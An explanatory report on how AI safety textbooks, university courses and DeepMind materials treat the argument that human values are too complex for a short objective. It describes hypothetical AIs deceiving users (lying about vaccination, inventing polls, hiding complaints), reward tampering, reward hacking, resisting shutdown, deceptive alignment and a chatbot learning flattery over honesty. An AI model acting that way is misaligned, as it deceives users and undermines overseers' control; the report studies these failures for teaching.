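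The argument counts as "absorbed" if the textbook's explanation implies that no short objective would be adequate for human values, and two passages come close enough to count. In the section on structural errors, Hendrycks says that reflecting more of our values takes a larger and more detailed set of proxies, and that an optimiser can exploit the gaps left by simple ones. In the discussion of Asimov, he shows how much a single word can hide, then rejects the idea that any set of rules or axioms could ensure safety. Both objections apply more broadly than to one badly chosen measure.

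The hedonist's objection is still a reason not to use a stronger label. Hendrycks never argues that the pleasure theory is false, so his students get the practical conclusion, that simple objectives are unsafe, without the philosophical claim Yudkowsky used to support it. This is an advantage in a textbook, because a student who believes that only pleasure matters can still learn why it would be reckless to give a powerful AI that goal while other people, and perhaps the student, might be wrong about it.

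## How does the AI Safety Atlas treat it?

*AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) is a free online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). Its main author, Markov Grey, used to write scripts for Rational Animations, the channel that animated the story of the Outcome Pump. Each of the book's nine chapters has a guiding question, and the question for the sixth, on specification, is "Why is telling AI systems what we want so hard?" The complexity-of-value argument is one of many answers in that chapter and takes up two short passages, so the chapter gets the label "absorbed". The next chapter, on why AIs might pursue unintended goals, gets the label "reframed".

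### Why rewards are hard to write

In *Specification*, Grey and Segerie start with a primer on reinforcement learning, explain how rewards fail, and then turn to methods that learn from people. They attribute the difficulty to a different source at almost every step.

| Step | What goes wrong | Source of the difficulty | Would it remain if people wanted only one simple thing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward design | Nobody can write down everything a request implies | Complex and poorly understood values | Mostly not |
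| Reward shaping | The agent pursues rewards that were only meant to guide it | The learner's need for frequent rewards | Yes |
| Goodhart's law | A measure and the goal come apart | Imperfect measures and strong optimisation | Yes, if the thing were hard to measure |
| Reward hacking | The agent exploits a loophole or a bug | Imperfect measures and faulty code | Yes |
| Reward tampering | The agent interferes with the reward process | The optimiser | Yes |
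| Learning by imitation | Behaviour doesn't reveal what people want | Human error and hidden knowledge | Yes |
| Learning from feedback | The learned reward misrepresents what people want | Fallible judges, limited data and complex preferences | Partly |

The AI Safety Atlas makes the claim about values at the start of its section on specification gaming. It states that expressing the full intention behind a request "equates to conveying all human values" along with the cultural context, both of which people still understand poorly. This is very close to Yudkowsky's conclusion that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality. Similar wording is common in the field. In the Alignment Forum wiki entry *Outer Alignment*, markovial, Pace and Dakara write that conveying the intention is equivalent to conveying "the sum of all human values and ethics".

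Grey and Segerie don't argue for the claim. They next ask the reader to imagine writing a reward that would make a simulated robot do a backflip. CeSIA's *Learning from feedback* reports what happened when OpenAI tried this. A hand-written reward took two hours to write and produced a rather inelegant backflip. The robot did better when a person watched two attempts and picked the one that looked more like a backflip, about 900 times.

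Each choice between two attempts carries at most one bit, so the person supplied at most 900 bits. Yudkowsky's stand-in figure for human values was 13,333 bits, only about fifteen times as many. If length were the only obstacle, a small team of raters could supply that many bits in a few weeks. The backflip example therefore gives no reason to think that human values are unusually complex.

The discussion of reward shaping suggests why the boat's designers didn't simply reward finishing the race. Many learning algorithms begin by acting at random, and they learn nothing until they happen to earn a reward. Suppose success takes twenty correct moves in a row, with four options for each. A random player will succeed about once in 4^20 attempts, or once in 1.1 trillion. Researchers met this problem in the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must take many steps to reach a key. Designers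 therefore add small rewards for apparent progress, as they did for the boat, and the agent may pursue those rewards instead of the goal. Even a short, clear goal can need a proxy, because the agent can't learn from the goal alone.

CeSIA's *Optimization* illustrates Goodhart's law with the Soviet nail factory that Hendrycks also uses. It adds that a moderate increase in optimisation power sometimes causes a drastic increase in reward hacking. If that happens often, a reward that works well for one system gives little assurance about a slightly stronger one. Like Yudkowsky's fragility argument, this explains how a reward that seems adequate can fail badly. But the explanation depends on the optimiser's strength, not on the complexity of human values, so it would apply equally to a target for nail production.

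Grey and Segerie return to complexity when they explain reward hacking. They write that a reward function has to "boil a complicated system down to a single value", which nearly always involves simplification. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a function that returns one number can be as long as you like. Even a program that perfectly captured a person's moral judgment could return one number for each outcome. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the length of the program. Grey and Segerie make a stronger point when they add that even a perfectly specified reward may be open to hacking, because the code that implements it may have bugs.

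Reward tampering has the least to do with values. The agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, for instance by blocking a sensor, rewriting the reward function or directly changing the stored reward value. An AI meant to make paperclips could do this as easily as one meant to make people flourish. In one suspected case that does involve human values, recommendation algorithms on social media may change their users' emotions so that the users click "like" more often. An objective learned from people is open to this kind of tampering because the people are part of the reward process.

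### What can a machine learn from people?

The rest of the chapter covers attempts to avoid hand-written rewards. CeSIA's *Learning from imitation* begins with behavioural cloning, which trains a model to copy what an expert does. One problem is that the expert knows things the model doesn't. People seldom ask about what they regard as common sense, so a model that copies their conversation also seldom asks, and it fills the gaps with invented facts. If the model instead knows more than the expert, copying the expert means discarding the extra knowledge.

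CeSIA recommends inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do, for cases where a reward is too intricate to program. But the method has a flaw that would exist even for very simple values and a person who never made mistakes. The value of a course of action is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ:

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If every reward is zero, V is zero whatever the person does, so any behavior is optimal. An observer who assumes the person is perfectly rational therefore can't rule out that they want nothing. Researchers have to add assumptions to exclude such useless answers.

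CeSIA ends this part with Christiano's "easy goal inference problem". BlueDot made the problem optional in 2024, but the Atlas keeps it in the main text. CeSIA concludes that modelling human mistakes is as complex as modelling human behaviour as a whole, which is a claim about the complexity of human psychology rather than of human values.

Learning from feedback avoids some of these problems because people judge results without having to produce them. One variant, narrow reward modelling, learns a reward for a particular task and doesn't try to find a "true human utility function". Its success suggests that not every request requires a machine to learn all human values. For example, a robot learned the backflip without learning anything about friendship or justice. The chapter's opening claim is more plausible when restricted to systems powerful enough to affect the other things people care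 about. Yudkowsky's story meets that restriction, since the Outcome Pump can bring about almost any physically possible event.

The chapter's other passage about complex values is in its discussion of the limits of RLHF. CeSIA first notes that human judges may be biased, easy to mislead or unable to assess hard tasks. Even if the judges were perfect, it argues, the reward model would still have trouble, because "human preferences are complex by nature". They depend on context and personality, change over time and are sometimes irrational, so CeSIA calls it "delusional" to expect one function to fit all of them perfectly. Even if the reward model were also perfect, the AI trained on it could still behave badly in new situations.

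That passage combines several obstacles, and only some of them concern the length of a description. If Anna prefers quiet evenings and Ben prefers parties, no single ranking of evenings fits both. A function that also takes the person, the date and the circumstances as inputs can fit both, and it is simply longer. Someone still has to decide what to do when Anna and Ben share a flat. Irrational preferences are a more stubborn obstacle. If somebody prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a function u that matched their choices would need

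u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),

which is impossible for a program of any length. Yudkowsky assumed that a finite description captures all of a person's judgments. CeSIA's point about irrationality suggests that a faithful description of someone's choices might not give an AI a consistent goal to pursue.

The chapter comes close to presenting the specification problem as obsolete only in its discussion of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without first building a separate reward model. CeSIA suggests that this could avoid the challenge of finding a safe numerical objective. But people still have to supply the preferences, with all the limits just described, and DPO does not extend those preferences to cases that nobody has judged. A correction to the chapter's AI-generated audio version warns that DPO has serious problems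 on inputs unlike those in training.

### How does the chapter on generalisation differ?

CeSIA ends its discussion of RLHF by recommending the term "instruction-tuned" over "aligned" for models trained this way. It argues that such training is at best a superficial form of outer alignment and may not help with "inner alignment, which is what real AI safety researchers are more centrally concerned about". CeSIA thus ranks inner alignment, the problem of what motivates a model, above the problem covered in the chapter's preceding hour of reading.

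CeSIA lists many failures of RLHF, however, so the two chapters shouldn't be read as saying that learning from people has mostly solved specification and left only motivation. In the overview of the Atlas, Grey and colleagues say that these failures prepare the reader for the chapters on scalable oversight (supervising AIs at tasks that people can't easily judge) and generalisation. The Atlas leaves much of the remaining specification problem to scalable oversight. In *Generalization*, Grey presents goal misgeneralisation as a separate kind of failure, which could occur even with a perfect reward.

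CeSIA's *Goal Misgeneralization* explains why by comparing reinforcement learning to breeding dogs. A trainer tells a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the others. After many generations the dogs sit on command. People usually imagine that a dog learns to sit because it wants a biscuit, but none of these dogs has ever received one, and they needn't know what a biscuit is. Similarly, reinforcement learning makes some behaviour more likely, and the trained system may or may not care about reward. The dogs might even be responding to lip movements, in which case they will ignore a trainer who turns away.

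The experiments in the chapter have simple goals. In one, an agent trained to fetch a coin developed a habit of running to the right. The researchers fixed this by putting coins in random places during training, without changing the reward. In another, an agent was rewarded for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. Chopping as fast as possible did no harm while the agent was clumsy, but once it became skilled, it kept chopping at full speed and destroyed the forest. The agent's own improvement created the new situation, so the same thing could happen to a system that never stops training.

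CeSIA's clearest case of an AI that knows what its user wants but doesn't care is a hypothetical one from DeepMind. An assistant that arranges a user's social life learns to book restaurants, because the user has always liked meeting friends there. When a pandemic begins, the assistant understands that the user would now prefer a video call. But it has acquired the goal of booking restaurants, so it lies about the effects of vaccination to persuade the user to go. The example shows that the failure is conceivable, and the chapter has no comparable result from a real language model.

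In the same discussion, CeSIA draws a pessimistic lesson from the fact that language models acquire knowledge before developers shape their goals. A competent model already knows the difference between obvious and subtle lies, so training against lying may only push it from obvious lies to subtle ones. CeSIA suggests that the model would never lie if developers trained its goals first. Carlsmith draws nearly the opposite conclusion, since he thinks that learning early what honesty means makes honesty more likely to become a motive. CeSIA is right that a concept of subtle lying makes subtle lying possible, but training goals first faces the difficulty Bensinger raised in 2013, that developers can't easily give a system the goal of honesty before it has any idea what honesty is.

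The chapter also draws the boundary between the two problems in an unusual place. It defines outer alignment as getting appropriate behaviour on the training distribution (the range of situations the system meets in training), and robustness as never behaving unexpectedly on any input. An AI might, for example, learn values from examples in which nobody's consciousness is ever at stake. On Arbital's account, its description of human values may lack the most important part, but by CeSIA's definition outer alignment has succeeded and any later disaster is a failure of robustness. Cases that Yudkowsky used to show that value is fragile become problems of generalisation, although the missing value is the same in both accounts.

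### What did readers of the 2023 version object to?

The specification chapter grew out of *AI Safety 101*, a 2023 forum post on reward misspecification. Its author wanted an introductory textbook for master's students in machine learning and people with a similar technical background. The author planned to follow the structure of BlueDot's AI Safety Fundamentals course with many changes to the content, which explains why the Atlas resembles BlueDot's 2023 course more than BlueDot's current courses do. The author also aimed for 40 to 60 minutes of reading per chapter and didn't intend to cover every argument, so a short treatment of any one argument may be due to a lack of space.

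The post already contained the sentence about conveying all human values, word for word, and none of the readers' comments addressed it. One reader objected to the post's account of Goodhart's law, in which an AI does everything it can to maximise its reward. The reader proposed saying instead that training with a flawed reward reinforces unwanted behaviour, and that an AI which explores more widely is more likely to find such behaviour. The author added the reader's wording to the post and replied that an earlier draft had included a subsection on this point, which was now going into the chapter on goal misgeneralisation.

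The Atlas did not include that correction. In January 2026 CeSIA's section on optimisation still had the original sentence, which says "the AI agent will do everything it can to maximize the reward function". One chapter later, CeSIA tells students that reward is generally "not actually the thing that RL agents are optimizing". The contradiction affects how important the complexity of human values seems. If an AI always maximised its reward, writing the right reward would be most of the problem, and the complexity of human values would be a central obstacle. But if rewards only reinforce behaviour, even a perfect reward might produce an AI that pursues something else. Students who stop after the specification chapter will learn an older view than the one CeSIA holds.

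Other comments asked for more evidence. One recommended a 2022 study by Leo Gao and colleagues that measured how the true reward first rises and then falls as a system optimises a learned proxy. It also recommended a later paper on limiting the damage by stopping training early. This would have been valuable because the Atlas asserts that more optimisation makes a proxy worse but doesn't show how much is too much. Another comment noted that feedback generally preserves more information about a reward than demonstrations do, which helps explain why researchers moved from imitation to feedback. CeSIA's sections on these subjects include neither point.

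The specification chapter's page lists its last update as 1 December 2023, and the generalisation chapter's page lists 13 December. The date for the specification chapter can't be right for the whole text, since its section on feedback cites several works from 2024. The post that the chapter expands ended with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles. The Atlas also covers the limits of RLHF and states that human preferences are complex by nature. The expansion therefore made the claim about complex values more prominent, while BlueDot was moving its own readings on the subject to the optional list.

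A larger revision may change this. In *AI Safety Atlas*, a 2025 funding proposal on Manifund, Grey's team listed specification and generalisation among four chapters due for significant improvement. Students had rated the older chapters 3.7 out of 5 on average, and the newer ones 4.2. For the generalisation chapter, the team planned to add more experiments and research on why training finds some solutions and not others. It would write a new chapter on agent foundations, MIRI's old research programme, only if it received the largest of four possible grants, €183,000. More than 400 students had used the Atlas by then, at universities including the École normale supérieure in Paris and in programmes such as ML4Good.

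### Do the chapters on risks and strategies mention complex values?

The chapter on risks, which comes before the two technical chapters, makes a better argument for complexity than either of them. CeSIA's *Misalignment Risks* asks the reader to imagine writing a complete set of rules for "being helpful". The rules would have to cover countless special cases that people handle by intuition. This makes the same point as the Outcome Pump with an everyday example, and it supports the general claim because helpfulness is a large part of what people want from any assistant.

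The same section shows how much a short request can leave open. An AI told to fetch coffee could obey literally, make the coffee the way the person likes it, suggest tea because coffee would be unhealthy, or refuse requests that would harm the person. CeSIA mostly limits itself to what the person intends and sets aside philosophical proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Jones made a similar choice for BlueDot, and both leave the complexity of values implicit in the word "intends".

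CeSIA also warns that at superintelligent levels the gap between what people specify and what they want becomes "existentially dangerous". For example, an AI in charge of energy infrastructure might meet its efficiency targets by eliminating human energy use. This is the closest the section comes to saying that value is fragile, but the targets in the example leave out nearly everything people care about, and CeSIA doesn't claim that a small omission would be enough to cause catastrophe. CeSIA then says that even a perfect specification would not solve alignment, because developers train modern AI systems rather than building them to pursue a stated objective. An AI might also resist being switched off to achieve a goal that is entirely correct.

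In the chapter on strategies, CeSIA's *AI Safety is Challenging* uses "complexity" to mean the unpredictable behaviour of large neural networks rather than the complexity of human values. Its statement that a simple solution probably doesn't exist is likewise about safety measures. The section does include a remark that bears on Barnett's argument. The worst failures may appear only in more advanced systems, so developers' ability to train GPT-4 to follow instructions may be no reason to worry less about them. "Superseded" would therefore be the wrong label for the Atlas.

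It would also be wrong to say that the Atlas kept the argument. Without the two passages about complex values in the specification chapter, there would still be a case that alignment is hard, based on Goodhart's law, reward tampering, human error and goal misgeneralisation. The strategies chapter also doesn't use the argument where it would obviously fit. There, CeSIA lists "What is valuable?" among the open questions that affect how bad a loss of control would be, and mentions Robin Hanson and Richard Sutton, who compare AIs that take over the economy to children who grow up and take over from their parents. Yudkowsky wrote "Value is Fragile" to answer people who welcomed a future of that kind. CeSIA cites Hanson and Sutton to show why well-informed people disagree, and doesn't reply to them.

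## How do university courses and laboratory teaching materials treat it?

A Stanford course on moral agency absorbs the complexity-of-value argument into a classroom game and then moves on to disagreement between people. Courses at Harvard and Princeton omit it, Google DeepMind's teaching material reframes it, and a long survey led from Peking University absorbs it. These labels come from a small sample of three university courses from 2025 or 2026 with public reading lists, and three texts in which researchers explain alignment to non-specialists. The courses, chosen for contrast, are one that is half philosophy, a research seminar, and one built around student debates. All three are at wealthy American universities, so the sample can't show how common each treatment is.

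Two other courses were nearly included. Stanford (2024) also offers CS120, a course on safe AI, but its public schedule is two years old and lists several required readings as "TBD". *AI Safety and Alignment* (Barez, 2025) outlines a five-day Oxford course with a lab on specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, but it lists only topics, not readings.

### Stanford's red-teaming game

Jared Moore and David Gottlieb teach CS186, which is also a philosophy course. The syllabus they published in *How to make a moral agent* (Moore and Gottlieb, 2026) consists mostly of moral philosophy and psychology. Students read David Hume, who held that reason alone cannot motivate anyone, and Bernard Williams, who held that a moral reason moves people only if it appeals to a motive they already have. They also read Christine Korsgaard, who argues that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing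 humanity in others. Their disagreement is an older form of the dispute over the orthogonality thesis. A month before they reach alignment, students therefore consider whether a fully rational agent could be selfish.

Moore and Gottlieb's lecture slides, *Alignment*, introduce misspecification with examples collected by Krakovna and colleagues, and then set a game. A Red Team looks for ways to satisfy a specification that produce bad results. A Blue Team rewrites the specification to keep its intention and make it harder to abuse, like the Outcome Pump's owner adding patches. The three specifications are short versions of well-known moral theories. The attacks in this table illustrate what a Red Team might try.

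| Specification | Possible attack | What the attack exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total well-being of all sentient beings | Fill the world with brains set to maximum happiness | Goods that "well-being" omits if it means pleasure |
| Make the worst-off as well-off as possible | Spend nearly everything on a slight improvement for one incurably ill person | A rule that gives everyone else no weight |
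| Bring about the world that the most people most want | Choose a world that 40% of people love and 60% dread | Disagreement |

Only the first attack depends on people valuing many things. The third would work even if everyone's values were extremely simple. Suppose 100 people each have values that consist only of a ranking of three possible worlds. World A is the favourite of 40 people, B of 35 and C of 25, and everyone who favours B or C ranks A last. The specification selects A, although 60 people would prefer either of the others.

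The alignment unit gets the label "absorbed". Moore and Gottlieb don't state that every short specification will fail, and a Blue Team might win. But the game tests some of philosophers' best short specifications, so a student who sees them all fail will naturally doubt the rest. The required reading supports that inference. It includes Nick Tarleton's paper on coherent extrapolated volition, which the syllabus describes as a way for AI systems to learn to do the right thing without being told explicitly. There would be little need for such a method if a short explicit instruction worked.

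### From one person's values to everybody's

The lecture also changes subject at coherent extrapolated volition, and the rest of it is mainly about conflict between people. In the passage that Moore and Gottlieb quote, Yudkowsky asks what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster", which corrects for mistakes a single person might make. He then restricts the result to cases where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere", which deals with conflict.

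Moore and Gottlieb next list decisions that bind people in the future: getting a tattoo, signing a directive that asks for euthanasia if one loses one's mental acuity, exterminating a species of mosquito that spreads malaria, and launching satellites that cover the night sky with Harry Potter spoilers. They write that alignment would mean giving the right answers to such questions "for everyone". The tattoo and the directive affect mainly one person, but Moore and Gottlieb treat that person's future selves as other people who have to live with the choice. Students have by then read Derek Parfit's argument that there is no self over and above physical and psychological resemblance. Deciding what one person wants can therefore also involve deciding whose wishes should count.

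The slides end with research on how people's values differ, including a "roadmap to pluralistic alignment" that Moore co-wrote. He had also given a guest lecture on "multivalue alignment" in Stanford's CS120. The emphasis on disagreement may therefore reflect his own research more than any general view in the field.

The claim that values are complex is different from the claim that they are plural. If Vᵢ is the function that ranks outcomes by person i's values, complexity means that K(Vᵢ), the length of its shortest description, is large. Plurality means that Vᵢ and Vⱼ differ for some pair of people i and j. A person who wants only silence and a neighbour who wants only music have simple values that conflict. People can also share the same complex values.

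The remedies also differ. More data or a better model can help with complexity, because a machine can learn what somebody values. But even perfect knowledge of all 100 rankings in the earlier example would not settle which world to choose. Somebody has to pick a rule for combining them, such as Hendrycks's moral parliament, and a very short rule may be unfair.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whose work Moore and Gottlieb assign, gives a reason to start from disagreement. According to *AI, Values, and Alignment*, a set of notes on his argument, building AI around a single moral doctrine would impose it on people who reject it and could lead to a form of domination. Gabriel would instead look for principles that people with different beliefs can all endorse, such as human rights. His argument would be just as strong if hedonism were true and could be stated in one sentence, so a teacher who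 accepts it can teach a serious problem without the complexity thesis. But students may then conclude that an AI would be safe if it served only one person, which the Outcome Pump example contradicts, since the mother dies even though the device has only one user.

Moore and Gottlieb also discuss a 2024 proposal by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that might reduce how much people need to specify. Developers would align an AI with norms for its social role, negotiated by the people affected, rather than with anyone's preferences. The norms of a good accountant cover much less than everything people care about. This helps only as long as the AI has no more power than a person in that role would have.

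### Measurement and scale at Harvard

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, taught Harvard's first AI safety course in autumn 2025. In his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, he wrote that the course would focus particularly on measurement and scale. He observed that once AI researchers can measure an objective, they can usually improve on it. He also wanted students to ask whether each safety problem and each remedy gets better or worse as systems grow.

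Both themes could have led to the complexity-of-value argument. If people reliably improve whatever they measure, an objective that leaves something out is dangerous. With scale, models understand people better but may also become better at exploiting a flawed reward. *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, a write-up of the first lecture by the students Jay, Natalia and Atticus, concentrates on the improved understanding. It reports the view that more capable models are easier to align, partly because they "better understand nuanced human intents", and says that experience so far favours this view. It adds that stronger models may fail more catastrophically.

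The students' notes describe three approaches to defining alignment: abstract principles such as Asimov's laws, training in good character, and long documents that specify how a model should behave. The students say that even the long documents inevitably have gaps. This is close to Yudkowsky's point about patches, but they don't claim that no short objective would work. They list misspecification as one of nine kinds of failure and give the example of a coding assistant that hard-codes the results its user expects.

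Barak's own view of alignment makes the content of human values less central. The third thesis of his *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) is that alignment is about "robust reasonable compliance" and not about loving humanity. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), he says he believes developers can build AIs that follow the words and intent of instructions, though he doesn't defend the claim there. Like Jones's definition of alignment, Barak's thesis leaves much of the complexity of human values implicit in a single word, here "reasonable". In the course introduction, he left open for his students whether the goal should be following instructions, having good values or something else.

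Among the readings on the *CS 2881R* course site (Barak, 2025), "Inverse Reward Design" comes closest to the complexity-of-value argument. This 2017 paper, listed under the week on scheming and reward hacking, proposes that a machine should treat the reward its designers wrote as evidence of what they want, not as a definitive statement of it. A designer who has only thought about grass and dirt paths will write a reward that ignores lava, so a robot that meets lava should be cautious. The proposal directly addresses incomplete objectives but doesn't require human values to be complex, so the course is labelled "omitted".

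One of the course's experiments bears on the argument. A conjecture on Arbital is that values have no simple core, so good conduct on some moral problems gives little assurance about others. Valerio Pepe, a student, tested a similar idea. He prompted a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, to answer 6,000 bioethics questions according to four principles, then trained it on its own answers. Its alignment score on questions about environmental policy rose from 77.6 to 82.4.

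This is weak evidence for a common core. Another copy of the same small model awarded the scores, and the answers also became more coherent. In a second experiment, Pepe trained the model on its own answers to a general collection of prompts, and its alignment score rose from 76.6 to 87.85. That test used different questions and GPT-4o as the judge, so the two gains aren't directly comparable. But the score rose without any special training in ethics, and the first gain may have had the same cause.

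The omission probably has more to do with the course's format than with Barak's opinions. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, the head teaching assistant describes a research seminar in which students reproduced recent papers. The assistant wanted assignments that are hard to do and easy to check, such as recreating a paper's main figure, which is not possible with a thought experiment about wishes.

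### Debates at Princeton

Henderson's (2025) Princeton seminar, *COS 598A*, gives the specification problem a more prominent place. One week begins with "How do we specify the right rewards?" and covers specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. The next week's questions end with "Whose values?", so Princeton students, like Stanford's, move from writing an objective to choosing whose values it should reflect.

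Panels of students pick papers from a long list and argue for or against them, and the rest of the class scores each paper before and after the debate. One option is "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment", by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield. They observe that no contract covers every contingency, and that courts and customs supply the missing terms. An AI's reward function is incomplete in the same way, but has no such institutions to fill its gaps unless somebody builds them. This general claim about specifications comes from law and economics and doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's essays. A panel that chose the paper would introduce the class to something very like his argument, but Henderson doesn't require anyone to choose it, so the course is labelled "omitted".

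In the same seminar, Barak gave a guest lecture on deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. Like the legal standards that Hendrycks recommends, these rules can be fairly short because applying them draws on a lot of existing knowledge.

### What does DeepMind mean by "knowingly"?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, divides the risks from AI into misuse by people, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks that arise when many parties interact. It defines misalignment as occurring when an AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". Taken literally, this applies only to a system that knows what its developer intends, and harm caused by a system that doesn't know is a mistake. The paper leaves mistakes out of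 scope, on the grounds that ordinary safety engineering should make severe harm from them unlikely.

The full definition is much wider. Behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training process. The system need not be able to put it into words. A loan model that has learned a bias against a minority is misaligned in this sense, and so is a trading system that sincerely believes its insider trading is legitimate. Extrinsic reasons lie in the outside world. An AI that jokes about death with no way to know that the user is at a funeral has made a mistake, but it is not misaligned.

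The short and full definitions classify Yudkowsky's story differently. Suppose developers train a rescue robot with a reward for moving the mother away from the building, and it throws her out of a window. If the robot has no idea that anyone wants her alive, this is a mistake under the short definition, which depends on what the system knows about human intent. The full definition makes it misalignment, because Shah and colleagues interpret "know" broadly enough to include a badly specified objective and count an incorrect reward function among the intrinsic reasons. Someone who reads only the summary will learn about a motivation problem but miss the specification problem that the full definition includes.

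Shah and colleagues name specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation as the two sources of misalignment. Their greatest concern is deceptive alignment, where an AI pursues a long-term goal that it knows people don't want and deliberately disempowers them. They think this requires both sources and greater capabilities. They call specification gaming very common and hard to avoid, but consider it anywhere from very unlikely to plausible that misgeneralisation will produce harmful long-term goals.

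The claim that deceptive alignment requires specification gaming seems too strong. The argument for it is that a deceptive system can score better than an honest one by exploiting a flawed specification. But with a perfect specification the two might tie, as Bensinger's pi-calculator would tie with an AI that wanted diamonds, and a tie does not remove the deceptive system.

This report labels the paper "reframed". Shah and colleagues say that a specification that captures what people want is difficult to design, but they don't say that human values are too complex for a short specification. Misgeneralisation would remain even if people had a perfect function for judging outcomes, because a system can only train on a finite number of cases. They restrict their approach to systems at about the level of the top 1% of skilled adults, and leave new risks from superintelligence for later. Yudkowsky's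 argument is strongest for systems that optimise far harder than these.

In one of the paper's scenarios, an AI helping to plan a city decides that every neighbourhood should have the same layout. It knows that most people would dislike this but believes they would agree "if they knew better", so it invents polls and hides complaints. The AI is appealing to something like people's extrapolated wishes. Shah and colleagues treat the scenario as misalignment because the AI deceives people and takes the decision away from them. But they also suggest, as a possible cause, that the AI knows people would object even with all the relevant information, which contradicts the belief they have just given it. In that version the AI is overriding people. If it is instead right that they would agree, the scenario raises the question Moore and Gottlieb put to their students in the Stanford lecture, whether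 paternalism is ever appropriate.

DeepMind's proposed remedy is informed oversight, in which the overseers know everything the AI knew when it acted and always judge correctly whether to endorse the result. Nobody has to write down human values, because the overseers use their own. The difficult part is instead judging correctly, because people would have to do this even for plans they could not have thought of themselves.

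### DeepMind's 75-minute course

Google DeepMind's *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* covers the same approach in recorded talks and exercises. A ten-minute talk, "Where can misaligned goals come from?", discusses both specification and goal misgeneralisation, and is followed by a quiz. In the table that accompanies the quiz, Shah and Krakovna's *AGI safety course workbook* distinguishes three kinds of failure by whether the training data were incorrect and whether the system acts competently towards a goal. In specification gaming, the data were incorrect and the system acts competently. In goal misgeneralisation, the data were fine but the system competently pursues something else. In capability misgeneralisation, the data were also fine, but the system doesn't act competently.

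The examples have simple goals. In one, developers want a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they reward it when the bottom face of the red block is high enough. The robot gets the reward by flipping the red block over instead. In another, people want a robot to push one box into a hole, but under their metric it earns a point for every box it pushes in. One extra clause would correct the metric.

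The argument would also fit naturally into that exercise. Shah describes a program that considers every possible plan, predicts the consequences, scores them with a metric M and carries out the highest-scoring plan. The Outcome Pump works similarly, so one could ask students what M would have to contain. In the workbook, students instead invent cases where a system would try to stay switched on, gain resources or trick people. The course gets the label "reframed" because it attributes extreme risk to planning towards a misaligned goal, and such a goal can arise even when the training data are correct.

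DeepMind's account also reaches university classrooms. In *Societal Impacts and Agent Safety*, Ammanabrolu thanks the company's AGI safety team for its input to a lecture. He answers the question "Why is alignment hard?" by distinguishing the reward function from how the system behaves after optimising it. This distinction applies to stacking blocks as much as to running a society.

### A survey for beginners

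Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) describe their survey, *AI Alignment*, as comprehensive yet beginner-friendly. They attribute most alignment failures to reward hacking or goal misgeneralisation. They trace reward hacking to proxy rewards, which they say are often easy to measure but frequently miss part of what people want, and they cite work suggesting that oversimplification is a key cause of the problem. They also warn that a reward model trained on human comparisons may learn an incomplete version of human values.

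The source they cite for that warning is a 2020 paper by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which comes closer to a proof of fragility than anything else in the sample. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a person who cares about several things that compete for limited resources, and an AI whose objective includes only some of them. They give conditions under which continued optimisation makes the person worse off without limit.

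The loss from leaving a good out of an AI's objective depends on how that good combines with the others. An AI that divides ten units of resources between two goods, x and y, with an objective that includes only x, will choose x = 10 and y = 0. If the person's true utility is √(xy), that choice is worth 0, while an even split would have been worth 5. If it is √x + √y, the AI's choice is worth about 3.2 and the even split about 4.5, a loss of 29%. Omitting y loses all the value only when each good is worthless without the other, as happiness may be without anyone conscious to feel it.

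Ji and colleagues don't present this mathematics in their account of why misalignment happens, and "frequently" is weaker than Yudkowsky's claim that no short objective will do. The account still narrowly qualifies as "absorbed" because it attributes misalignment to simplification in general and extends the point to human values. A beginner who follows the citation will find a more exact argument than the survey's.

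## Which introductions still teach the argument at length?

Yudkowsky and independent writers now state the complexity-of-value argument more openly than universities or AI companies do. Most of these writers once used it to explain why nobody could write human values down, but now more often use it to explain why training might fail to make an AI care about those values.

### The critic that learns what users believe

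Simon Skade, who writes as Towards_Keeperhood, gives the fullest version of the argument in *What Values May an AI Learn?* (Skade, 2026). It is the third post in the LessWrong series *Advanced Intro to AI Alignment*. According to the opening post, *Overview and Foundations*, the series mainly covers methods that developers could use if they build artificial general intelligence within ten years.

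Skade asks the reader to imagine a chatbot with three parts. An actor proposes what to say. A world model forms beliefs about the facts and the user in order to predict how the user will reply. A critic reads the world model's internal activity and scores the proposed text. If the score is high, the chatbot sends the text; otherwise the actor looks for something better. A person then gives a reward based on whether the text seems harmless, helpful and honest, and training adjusts the critic to predict that reward. Because the critic's scores decide what the chatbot says, whatever the critic has learned to score highly is in effect the chatbot's goal.

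Early in training, the critic may only detect signs that the user will reply with a word like "great". Later it can learn more complicated patterns. Training favours patterns that predict reward well and are simple for a neural network to learn, though they may not seem simple to people.

Skade concludes that the rule "say what the user believes is true" would displace honesty in the chatbot's critic, or would stop it from developing at all. The chatbot is honest if its text matches what the world model believes. The world model probably makes that comparison already, because a mismatch affects how users react, so the critic could easily learn to mark mismatches down. This would often predict reward correctly, since raters punish statements they can tell are false. But raters miss some falsehoods, and they sometimes punish true statements because they are mistaken. The world model also keeps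 track of what the user believes, and marking down mismatches with the *user's* beliefs is about as simple a rule as honesty and predicts reward better.

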